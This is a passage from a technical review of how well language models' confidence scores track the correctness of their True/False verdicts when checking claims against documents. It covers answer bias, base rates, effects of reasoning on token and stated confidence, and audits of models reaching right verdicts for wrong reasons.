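In this field, AUROC can mean either how well P(True) ranks true claims above false ones or how well the confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The worked example used the second meaning. Suppose a model gives P(True) = 0.9 to 90 true and 10 false claims, and 0.1 to 10 true and 90 false ones. Its AUROC over claims is 0.90. But its confidence is 0.9 in all 200 verdicts, so its AUROC over errors is 0.5, and an editor with time to check 20 verdicts would do no better using the confidence to choose them than choosing at random.

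Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, found no clear benefit from using a model's confidence to choose which claims to send to a more expensive model. They tested this on 495 claims about short documents. Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a label and a probability but writes no text, judged each claim first, and the claims on which it had low confidence then went to GPT-6 Astra. The combination reached a balanced accuracy of 74.1 percent for $2.92 per thousand claims, while GPT-6 Astra alone scored 73.8 percent for $8.93. Sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random did as well as choosing them by confidence. Jev's probability separated true claims from false ones better than it separated Jev's correct verdicts from its errors. With only 495 claims, the test could have missed a small benefit from using confidence.

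### Opposite errors that cancel out

A model can pass a calibration test while its confidence is wrong for both verdicts. Suppose it gives 100 True verdicts and 100 False verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.8. The True verdicts are right 70 percent of the time and the False verdicts 90 percent. Overall, the verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, which matches the stated confidence, so the calibration error is 0. But someone who relies on a True verdict faces a 30 percent chance of error instead of the 20 percent implied by the confidence, and someone who double-checks the False verdicts will find half as many errors as expected.

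The cause is answer bias. Of the claims to which the model assigns a P(True) of 0.8, 70 percent are true, and of those to which it assigns 0.2, 10 percent are true. P(True) is therefore 10 points too high in both cases. The pooled test hides this because it treats a P(True) of 0.2 as 80 percent confidence in False, so overconfidence in True verdicts offsets underconfidence in False ones. Reporting calibration separately for True and False verdicts, or plotting P(True) from 0 to 1, shows the bias. Shifting the threshold or applying a content-free correction can then reduce it.

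### How rare errors change a False verdict

Most benchmarks have roughly as many false claims as true ones, or at least a far higher share of false claims than a good summary. This share affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. If a checker catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 15 percent of true ones, a claim it flags is more likely to be false in such a benchmark than in a good summary.

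| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | False verdicts that are right | True verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 84% | 81% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 142.5 of 950 | 22% | 99% |

The checker is equally good in both rows, but in the second row nearly four out of five of its warnings are false alarms. If s is the share of false claims it catches, w the share of true claims it wrongly flags and b the share of claims that are false, the chance that a False verdict is right is

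s × b / (s × b + w × (1 − b)).

Confidence numbers need the same adjustment. A checker calibrated on a balanced test may report 99 percent confidence in False, which means odds of 99 to 1. If 5 percent of claims are false, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds fall to 99 to 19, a confidence of about 84 percent. This assumes that the true and false claims are similar in both settings. They may not be, because the errors in a good summary are probably subtler than those in a benchmark.

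The balance of supported and unsupported claims also varies within benchmarks. Do Rosario and Atef took 45 claims from each of 11 datasets, and the number of supported claims per dataset ranged from 7 to 41. A confidence score calibrated on the pooled claims could therefore be far off for any one dataset. Their two models also wrongly accepted very different shares of unsupported claims, 23.2 percent for Jev and 14.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although their balanced accuracies were within a point of each other.

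### Early results and why they disagree

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had language models answer questions, then asked them whether each proposed answer was true and measured the probability they assigned to "True". *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of confidence in conversations, reports that this probability was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. Tian and colleagues (2023) instead asked models to state a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and found the stated probabilities better calibrated than those estimated by sampling answers.

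The difference may be partly due to how the models were trained. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training them as assistants makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. OpenAI documented this for GPT-4.

Token confidence also depends on the prompt used to measure it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models to four sets of questions and measured the token confidence of each answer after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same answers, which was better than token confidence after the bare question but worse than token confidence after the original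 prompt. A True/False checker should therefore use the probabilities from the request that produced the verdict, because scoring the word "True" afterwards with a shorter prompt measures something different.

### Self-verification with True and False tokens

Phalod tested Kadavath and colleagues' method on five small open models, using science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. The model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod then gave the same model the question and that answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used P(True), the probability of "True", as the confidence. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors with this self-check and with the likelihood score used to choose the answer.

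| Model | Science: likelihood | Science: self-check | Misconceptions: likelihood | Misconceptions: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On the science questions, self-checking gave Qwen2.5 7B a useful gain. If a user accepted the answers with the highest self-check scores and allowed 10 percent of those to be wrong, the user could keep 46 percent of all answers, compared with less than 1 percent using the likelihood score. On the misconceptions, TinyLlama's self-check did worse than chance, usually scoring wrong answers higher than right ones. A model that answers with a popular myth will probably also rate the myth as correct when it checks its answer.

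The science result may overstate how well the self-check works. Qwen2.5 7B got only 60 percent of those questions right under a rule that compares the likelihood of whole answers. Some of its errors may come from that rule, and the model could then easily recognise them when asked directly. The simpler total log-probability of the answer, not divided by its length, also did better than the average log-probability. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen2.5 7B on the misconceptions, higher than the self-check, and needed no second request. But this score is also used to choose the answers, so its AUROC and the self-check's cover slightly different sets of errors.

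Small changes in wording affected some models. Asking Qwen2.5 1.5B to audit the answer, rather than asking whether it was correct, raised its AUROC on the misconceptions from 0.55 to 0.62. In some settings the self-check ranked answers better than the likelihood score but was worse calibrated, so its output needs rescaling before it can be read as a probability.

Self-checks don't have to double the computation. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) added the checking question directly after the model's original answer to mathematics problems, instead of sending everything again in a new prompt. Calibration was about as good, and the method processed 88 percent fewer tokens. This saving should matter more when the prompt contains a book.

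### Stated confidence in newer proprietary models

Hsiao's study is closer to claim verification, because the models had to judge whether a source supported a text. Ten proprietary models gave a True or False verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 2,700 examples from nine datasets. A basic prompt defined the confidence levels. A longer prompt also warned the model that it had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told it to argue for True, then for False, and then decide. The table shows seven of the models. Calibration error is in percentage points and was calculated with equal numbers of verdicts in each bin.

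| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, longer prompt | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | Balanced accuracy, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 | 80.7% | 78.0% |
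| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | 83.3% | 83.0% |

The longer prompt reduced calibration error for all ten models, and nearly all of the reduction came from the warning. The warning alone lowered the error by an average of 4.5 points for the five older models and 3.6 for the five newer ones, while the debate alone changed almost nothing. The full prompt lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 for the newer ones. All ten models were overconfident to begin with, so the warning's effect on a model whose confidence is already about right remains untested. It might well make such a model too cautious.

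Newer models were not consistently better calibrated. GPT-5.4 had a larger calibration error than GPT-4o with both prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger one than Sonnet 4. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found no simple trend in the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing. Two models did better than the human tester.

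Hsiao concludes that stated confidence has become a better signal than token probabilities on newer models, but the evidence is narrower than that conclusion. It comes from four GPT models, since GPT was the only leading family that still returned probabilities across several releases. The models rated the quality of summaries instead of giving True/False verdicts, and the token-based score was an average over points on a rating scale, not P(True). Hsiao compared how well the scores tracked expert ratings, especially for subjective qualities. It remains an open question whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence for a True/False verdict on the same claims. The answer would have no practical use for Claude and recent Gemini models, since users can't obtain their token probabilities.

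### Confidence on long documents

None of these studies measured calibration on long documents. Phalod limited inputs to 256 tokens. The inputs in Do Rosario and Atef's test averaged 843 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and the collection they sampled includes all nine of Hsiao's datasets. Most of the other experiments used questions with no document.

The most relevant evidence is indirect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models rating their confidence in their own partial solutions gave the maximum rating significantly more often when the context contained other material. If the same happens with claims about books, confidence will rise or hold steady while accuracy falls, and a calibration error of 4 points on short passages could be much larger on a novel. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.9 has a calibration error of 0, but if its accuracy drops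 to 70 percent on longer texts and its confidence stays the same, the error becomes 20 points.

Users who need a reliable estimate of accuracy therefore have to measure it on labelled claims about documents of the length they work with. If accuracy is near 80 percent, about 200 True verdicts and 200 False verdicts would be enough to estimate the accuracy of each type to within 6 percentage points. Estimating accuracy separately at several levels of confidence would take several times as many verdicts.

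## How reasoning before the verdict changes its confidence

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the verdict token mostly shows how well the verdict matches the model's argument. If the argument ends with "so the claim is accurate", the probability of "True" will be close to 100 percent, even if the model misread the document.

### Where the uncertainty goes

The uncertainty moves from the verdict to the choice of argument. If r is a piece of reasoning that the model might write, the chance that a reasoned reply ends in True is an average over all such pieces:

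P(True | book, claim) = Σ P(r | book, claim) × P(True | book, claim, r).

Suppose the model argues for True in seven replies out of ten and for False in three. The token "True" has a probability of 99 percent after an argument for True and 1 percent after an argument for False. Its average probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70 percent. But a user who sends one request sees only one argument and a verdict with 99 percent confidence. Repeating the request would reveal the split, so agreement between replies can still be informative when the token probability no longer is.

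Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They tested it on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If s is the model's confidence in its answer, the change due to reasoning is

Δs = s(answer | question, reasoning) − s(answer | question).

As the reasoning went on, confidence rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Useful reasoning would raise it more for right answers.

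To remove the repetition, the researchers then took 3,900 open-ended questions for which the reasoning contained the final answer, masked every mention of it, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0 means a random order and 1 a perfect one. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Most of the drop on these questions therefore came from the answer's presence in the reasoning. The same test would be harder to run on True/False verdicts, because reasoning can make the verdict clear without using either word.

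The length of the reasoning was not the cause. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because models write more about hard questions.

Agreement among ten sampled answers held up much better than the answer's probability. On visual mathematics problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL 8B got 64 percent right and the version trained to reason got 80 percent. The ranking score of the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01, while that of agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.77. But agreement's score fell from 0.53 to 0.22 on identifying pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy.

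### Overconfidence and collapsed scores

Rescaling can repair overconfidence only if right verdicts still tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If every verdict gets 0.9995, the rescaled scores are also identical, so a reader can't use them to choose which verdicts to check.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* distinguishes overconfidence from what it calls polarisation, using scientific and mathematical questions. In one experiment, models chose among options A to D, and the probability of the chosen letter served as confidence. Many models trained as assistants put nearly all the probability on one letter, whereas the base models they came from spread it more widely. Mistral's assistant models were an exception. Extreme scores therefore have causes other than reasoning, and turning reasoning off does not guarantee useful scores.

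Among models trained to reason, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed onto it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote longer texts that weighed several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. This fits the repetition mechanism, since an argument that leaves the question open does not determine the next token. But the developers don't disclose enough about how they trained these models to establish the cause. The developer's name also doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave, because the Qwen3-VL model that did badly on visual mathematics belongs to the same family as Qwen3.

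### Signals from the written analysis

Among scores near 1, wrong verdicts can even tend to score higher than right ones. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) studied models that check a text against a source and return a written analysis and a yes/no verdict in JSON. GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict token a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4 percent of cases. The table gives the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones with that probability and with VERDI, a score calculated from the analysis.

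| Model | Summaries: token | Summaries: VERDI | FEVER: token | FEVER: VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

All the token scores for the Qwen models are below 0.5, so wrong verdicts tended to get slightly higher probabilities than right ones. Reversing the token score for Qwen3.5 27B on summaries would give 0.675, which is better than VERDI's 0.637. VERDI used labelled examples to weight its signals, but no labels were used to correct the direction of the token score, so the comparison overstates VERDI's advantage on summaries. On FEVER, reversing the token scores would give the Qwen models at most 0.58, and VERDI beat the reversed score for each of them.

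The study is only indirect evidence for the repetition mechanism. The Qwen models ran with thinking off, so any reasoning was in the written analysis. Qi and colleagues describe the verdict as the end of that analysis, but the answer field comes first in their sample prompt. If the models followed that order, they wrote the analysis after the verdict, so it could not have affected the verdict's probability, and the extreme values must have another cause.

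VERDI calculates three main signals:

- the share of reasoning steps with a conclusion that agrees with the final verdict,
- the share of the individual claims that fall on the majority side,
- the share of quoted text in the analysis that really appears in the source.

The method adds simple counts, such as the number of words, hedges and negations, and combines all the features in a logistic regression. It needs neither a second request to the model nor access to token probabilities. On 500 scientific claims, it reached an AUROC of 0.910 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.798 with GPT-5.4-mini.

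The first two signals fit poorly with the rule that one false part makes a claim false. In the paper's example, a text makes three statements about a job applicant. The CV supports two of them but doesn't mention that the applicant led a team of 12, so the verdict is correctly No. Only one of the three steps points to No (two by the paper's count), which would lower VERDI's confidence in the verdict. Correct False verdicts on long compound claims will often look inconsistent in this way.

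The simple counts also accounted for much of the method's performance. On FEVER, the number of negations alone had an AUROC of 0.718, close to the full method's 0.737. Because the number of negations largely indicates which verdict the model gave, this AUROC may partly reflect a difference in reliability between the two verdicts.

In a company system that checks job details against a source, VERDI flagged 22.9 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts for review, and these included 87.7 percent of the errors. VERDI is less effective when the model's reasoning is consistent but based on a misreading. In 59 percent of the errors on FEVER, at least four-fifths of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

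### Better accuracy, worse results at a strict threshold

A checker that runs on thousands of correct sentences must raise few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured recall, the share of bad items a model catches, with the threshold set so that the model wrongly flags at most 1 percent of good ones. One task was detecting unsafe prompts and replies. The other was hallucination detection, or deciding whether a source text supported an answer, which is very close to claim verification.

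The researchers compared each model with thinking on and off. They asked ordinary models either for a verdict alone or for reasoning first. For models that normally think, they suppressed the reasoning by starting the reply with an empty thinking block. In both conditions, they supplied the start of a JSON object up to the verdict field and read the probabilities of the two labels.

Each cell gives the result with thinking off and then on, in percent. A dash means that the paper gives no result.

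| Task and model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% | Recall at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama 8B | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 | 62.6 / 46.0 | – |
| Hallucination, Lynx 8B | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 | 59.0 / 60.5 | 71.6 / 77.9 |
| Hallucination, QwQ 32B | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 | 65.6 / 69.1 | 77.4 / 84.8 |
| Hallucination, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81.4 / 85.0 | 51.3 / 35.0 | 65.9 / 66.0 | 77.9 / 84.2 |
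| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1 / 85.7 | 54.4 / 53.3 | 69.6 / 68.2 | 81.5 / 86.8 |

Reasoning before the verdict raised average accuracy in 16 of 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered average recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate in all 19. At that rate, the fine-tuned safety model caught nearly three times as many unsafe items without reasoning as with it.

Accuracy depends on how many verdicts fall on the wrong side of 50 percent, while performance at a strict threshold depends on the scores of the worst false alarms. For one Llama model on the safety task, thinking reduced the number of false alarms from 1,095 to 453, correcting 705 and adding 63 new ones. But the false alarms that remain after reasoning tend to have scores near 1, as the correct alarms do.

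An invented checker shows the effect. It judges 1,000 supported and 1,000 unsupported claims, and its score is the probability of "False".

| Form of reply | Score | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Above 0.9 | 400 | 10 |
| Direct verdict | 0.5 to 0.9 | 350 | 240 |
| Direct verdict | Below 0.5 | 250 | 750 |
| After reasoning | Near 1 | 850 | 100 |
| After reasoning | Near 0 | 150 | 900 |

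On 1,000 supported and 1,000 unsupported claims, direct verdicts are right 75 percent of the time and verdicts given after reasoning are right 87.5 percent of the time. Limiting false alarms to 1 percent of the supported claims allows ten. With direct verdicts, a threshold of 0.9 meets this limit and catches 40 percent of the unsupported claims. Reasoning produces 850 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If the scores rank these alarms in random order, a threshold that keeps only ten false alarms keeps about 85 correct ones, or 8.5 percent of the unsupported claims. If all 950 scores are identical, only a threshold that flags nothing meets the limit.

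Which checker is better depends on how rare errors are and how much harm a false alarm does. In a summary of 1,000 sentences with 50 errors, the strict direct checker would catch 20 errors and raise about 10 false alarms. The reasoned checker at its default threshold would catch about 43 errors and raise 95 false alarms. An editor with time to look at only 30 sentences would prefer the direct checker, but the reasoned checker would be better for finding most of the errors.

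Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the verdict's probability at that point. In one case, the probability assigned to "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9 to 99 percent. The average over many false alarms rose similarly. Part of that rise comes from the selection, because an item counted as a false alarm only if its final probability was above 50 percent, but this doesn't explain why the average approached certainty.

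The evidence is stronger for safety than for hallucination detection. QwQ's recall at 1 percent fell on all nine safety datasets. The hallucination averages weight datasets by size and, judging by the figures, one of the six, HaluEval, supplies about two-thirds of the examples. With equal weights, turning thinking on would change QwQ's recall only from 29.7 to 28.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 30.0 to 30.2 percent, but Lynx 8B's would still fall from 32.5 to 22.7 percent.

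Reasoning can improve recall even at a strict false positive limit if it removes enough errors. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of supported answers after reasoning, and its recall at a 1 percent false positive rate was 70.6 percent, up from 26.6 percent without reasoning. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2 percent. Averaging also worked well on the other hallucination datasets, but it requires a second request and access to token probabilities.

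Another remedy was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain. This raised QwQ's thinking-mode recall from 21.5 to 40.1 percent on one dataset, but direct verdicts still did better overall.

### Token confidence against stated confidence

The same study compared token confidence with stated confidence, using QwQ's verdicts on the safety datasets. The table gives average recall at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

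| Confidence | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token confidence was better than stated confidence with or without thinking, but thinking narrowed the gap to 1.3 points by making token confidence worse and stated confidence better. The prompt also mattered. In the main experiment, where the prompt did not ask for a confidence number, QwQ's token-based recall with thinking on was only 8.1 percent.

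Stated confidence fails at strict false-positive limits because models use few different numbers. If a model gives its highest "unsafe" score to 3 percent of the safe texts, any threshold flags either all of those texts or nothing. Recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate is then zero, as it was for stated confidence on five of the nine datasets with thinking off and on four with it on. Over the whole range, the two kinds of confidence ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8.

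### The dispute over stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about reasoning in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, using six sets of questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures used, which were calibration error, Brier score and AUROC.

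Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. On trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B was right 73 percent of the time with a calibration error of 0.042, while the ordinary version was right 72 percent of the time with an error of 0.129. One of the six models should probably be left out, because the published scores for Qwen3 in thinking mode match those for QwQ to the last digit on all six datasets. Without it, reasoning still improves calibration in 27 of the remaining 30 comparisons.

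Two other studies found that more reasoning increased overconfidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers, and their overconfidence grew with longer reasoning. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports. As its thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percent.

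The studies disagree partly because they measured different kinds of confidence. In the QwQ comparison, which held the model, prompt and data constant, thinking moved token confidence and stated confidence in opposite directions. The losses in *Reasoning's Razor* and the gains found by Yoon and colleagues are therefore compatible. However, Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both used stated confidence, so the kind of confidence doesn't explain why their results differ.

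Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared reasoning models' confidence with their accuracy and with the same models at other levels of effort. A reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than an ordinary one. Even in Yoon's study, the reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55 percent. The ordinary models in that study also reasoned step by step, so the 33 wins show the benefit of a particular style of reasoning over a simpler one.

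The task affects the size of the calibration error more than whether reasoning reduces it. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had a calibration error of 0.042 on the trivia questions but 0.195 on a harder set of factual questions. Mei and colleagues also found good calibration on recalling facts and poor calibration on specialist questions. Yet reasoning models had the advantage on both factual and reasoning-heavy sets. The climate result is weak evidence about confidence in a verdict, because Gemini predicted how confident the scientists were in each statement rather than rating its own answers.

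The length of the reasoning seems to matter mainly because of what the extra text contains. When Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successively later points, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily up to the natural end. Adding "Wait," to make a model continue past that point did not reliably improve calibration further. They also removed the alternatives and changes of mind from the reasoning on the trivia questions, so that it led straight to the answer. This raised the Qwen-based model's calibration error from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150).

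Reasoning that considers how the answer could be wrong therefore seems to make stated confidence more accurate, while extra text that only repeats a conclusion probably doesn't. That could explain why higher effort settings increased overconfidence, although neither study tested this explanation on the other's models. Results were mixed when Mei and colleagues had models criticise earlier reasoning in a separate step before rating the answer. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

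### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these numbers estimate different things:

before reasoning: P(right | question),

after reasoning: P(right | question, reasoning, answer).

Confidence stated before reasoning is the chance that the model will succeed on such a request, while confidence stated after reasoning is the chance that this particular answer is right. The training method therefore gives each number its own target. If the model answers a question eight times and gets six right, the target before reasoning is 0.75 in all eight replies. The target after reasoning is 1 in the six correct replies and 0 in the two wrong ones.

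With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reduced calibration error on mathematics problems by 52.5 percent compared with the best method that used a single confidence number. It also had the lowest calibration error on science and trivia questions outside its training data. For a claim about a novel, a program could use the first confidence number to decide whether to send the claim to a stronger model before generating any reasoning. An editor could use the second number to decide whether to check the verdict.

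## Wrong grounds and recurring errors

In an example from Karpinska and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered False to a claim about Nora Roberts's novel *Inheritance* but gave the wrong reason. The claim was that Sonya befriends Trey's sister Anna and his cousin Owen, who becomes involved in solving the mystery of the lost brides. It is false because Owen is Sonya's cousin. The model's explanation accepted Owen as Trey's cousin and wrongly said that he doesn't try to solve the mystery. An answer-only prompt would not have revealed this mistake, and someone who used the explanation to correct the claim would have removed a true detail and kept the false one.

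Accuracy doesn't separate such verdicts from sound ones, but it gives a rough idea of how many to expect. Suppose half the claims are true, and a model settles some of them correctly from the text and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so it will have about as many lucky verdicts as wrong ones. If p is its accuracy, the lucky share of its right verdicts is

(1 − p) / p.

For a model that is right 75 percent of the time, that is one right verdict in three.

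### Explanations of right verdicts on NoCha

In 2024, three of the NoCha researchers read 293 explanations that five models had given for correct verdicts on seven books the researchers knew. The paper calls these 293 claims, but the total covers all five models, so many claims are probably counted more than once. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each model's accuracy on the full benchmark.

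| Model | Right verdicts checked | Wrong explanation | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 13 (16.9%) | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 15 (21.7%) | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 | 13 (28.3%) | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 27 (45.0%) | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 27 (65.9%) | 54% |

Each percentage is uncertain by 8 to 15 points because the samples are small. Even so, about a third of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash most of them did. Claude 3 Opus did much better than the formula predicts. Its errors may come more from confident misreadings than from guesses. A correct guess can also come with a vague explanation that contains nothing false.

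A correct verdict can rest partly on real evidence even when the explanation contains an error. Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim that, on Sigrid's boat, the character Seventeen admits he had the same underwater dream as Kat. The model found the line in which he says so, but it placed the conversation after a different rescue much later in the book, so it didn't confirm that he said it on the boat.

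Giving the verdict too early doesn't seem to be the main cause of unreliable explanations. Claude 3 Opus often used the word "true" or "false" in the first sentence of its explanation, while GPT-4o did so in only 1.1 percent of its replies, but GPT-4o's explanations were no more reliable.

### Later audits

Yu and colleagues had models judge whether their invented backstories were consistent with a novel, then checked the reasoning behind the verdicts on 100 of the backstories. The table shows how often each system answered correctly, and how often it did so for a valid reason.

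| System | Right answer | Right answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the novel | 68.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the novel | 65.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with retrieved passages | 66.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with retrieved passages | 66.3% | 47% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, with web search | 63% | 51% |
| People who knew the book | 82% | 79% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most right answers of any system but had the lowest score when reasoning was scored too. More than a third of its right answers relied on invalid reasoning, compared with about 4 percent for people. The systems differ from each other by a few cases out of 100, which could be chance, but the gap between the systems and people is far too large to be chance.

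Requiring a model to point to the error also lets a test measure wrong grounds without a human reading every explanation. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested models on 207 short stories with a planted contradiction and another 207 left unchanged. Models had to say whether a story contained a contradiction and, if so, mark the sentences that conflict. One score counted only the yes/no verdict. The other also required the model to mark at least one correct sentence on each side of the contradiction.

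The difference between the two scores is the share of all stories in which a model correctly reported a contradiction but pointed to the wrong place. Doubling that difference gives the share among stories that contained a contradiction.

| Reader | Right verdict | Right verdict and place | Flawed stories with the right verdict but the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 18% |
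| o1, low effort | 71% | 65% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| English students | 76% | 68% | 16% |

Llama 3.1 8B reported a contradiction in nearly every story, so it was right half the time, but it almost never found the planted one. The students also pointed to the wrong place in 16 percent of the flawed stories. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since an old fairy tale can contain contradictions that nobody planted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18 percent therefore probably overstates how often it misread the story.

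More recent models still have trouble showing where an answer comes from. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,124 questions about documents averaging 51 pages. Each reply had to list the pages used, mark the relevant regions on them, state the facts found there and give an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 78.9 percent of its answers correct. But no model supplied a complete chain of evidence for more than 29 percent of its correct answers.

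That figure overstates the problem for claim checking, because the hardest step was marking regions on a page image, which checking a claim about plain text doesn't require. The facts that the models stated are more relevant. On pages that the models had correctly identified, 77.4 percent of the facts from Claude Opus 4.7 and 68.7 percent of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human annotators' evidence. These rates include questions that the models got wrong, so they don't measure how often right answers had faulty support. The questions were also open-ended, so lucky answers should be rarer than among True/False verdicts.

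Using a second model to audit explanations is cheaper, but the audit can be wrong. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, used a model to check the labels and reasoning of all 1,533 items. The first instruction to the auditor described some items incorrectly, and correcting it removed 305 findings of serious faults in the reasoning alone. People who read groups of flagged items confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of them.

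### Recurring errors in content

Models' explanations and the researchers' notes on them suggest seven common errors. For most of these errors, the evidence is a handful of published cases, which show that the error happens but not how often.

| Error | Verdict it tends to produce | Would an explanation reveal it? | Evidence of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting what the text only implies | False | Usually, through wording such as "not explicitly stated" | Examples only |
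| Missing one false detail | True | Rarely, because the explanation tends to skip the detail too | Nearly half of 68 model errors in one review of short documents |
| Taking a lie or an aside as fact | Either | Only to someone who knows the scene | Examples only |
| Relying on a passage that a later one overturns | Either | Only to someone who knows the later passage | Examples only |
| Inventing a quotation | Either | Yes, if someone searches the text for it | Examples only |
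| Objecting to the wrong detail | False, often correctly | Yes, to someone who knows which detail is false | Up to 18 percent of flawed short stories for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Answering from outside knowledge | Whichever fits the model's memory | Sometimes, if it cites no passage | No direct count |

**Implied facts.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that Clover, a ghost in *Inheritance*, is benevolent, because the text doesn't say so outright. The text does show Clover playing music to cheer Sonya up and trying to protect her from an evil spirit. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave models retrieved passages: the models more often judged a backstory inconsistent, sometimes over minor or debatable points. The researchers give an example but no count.

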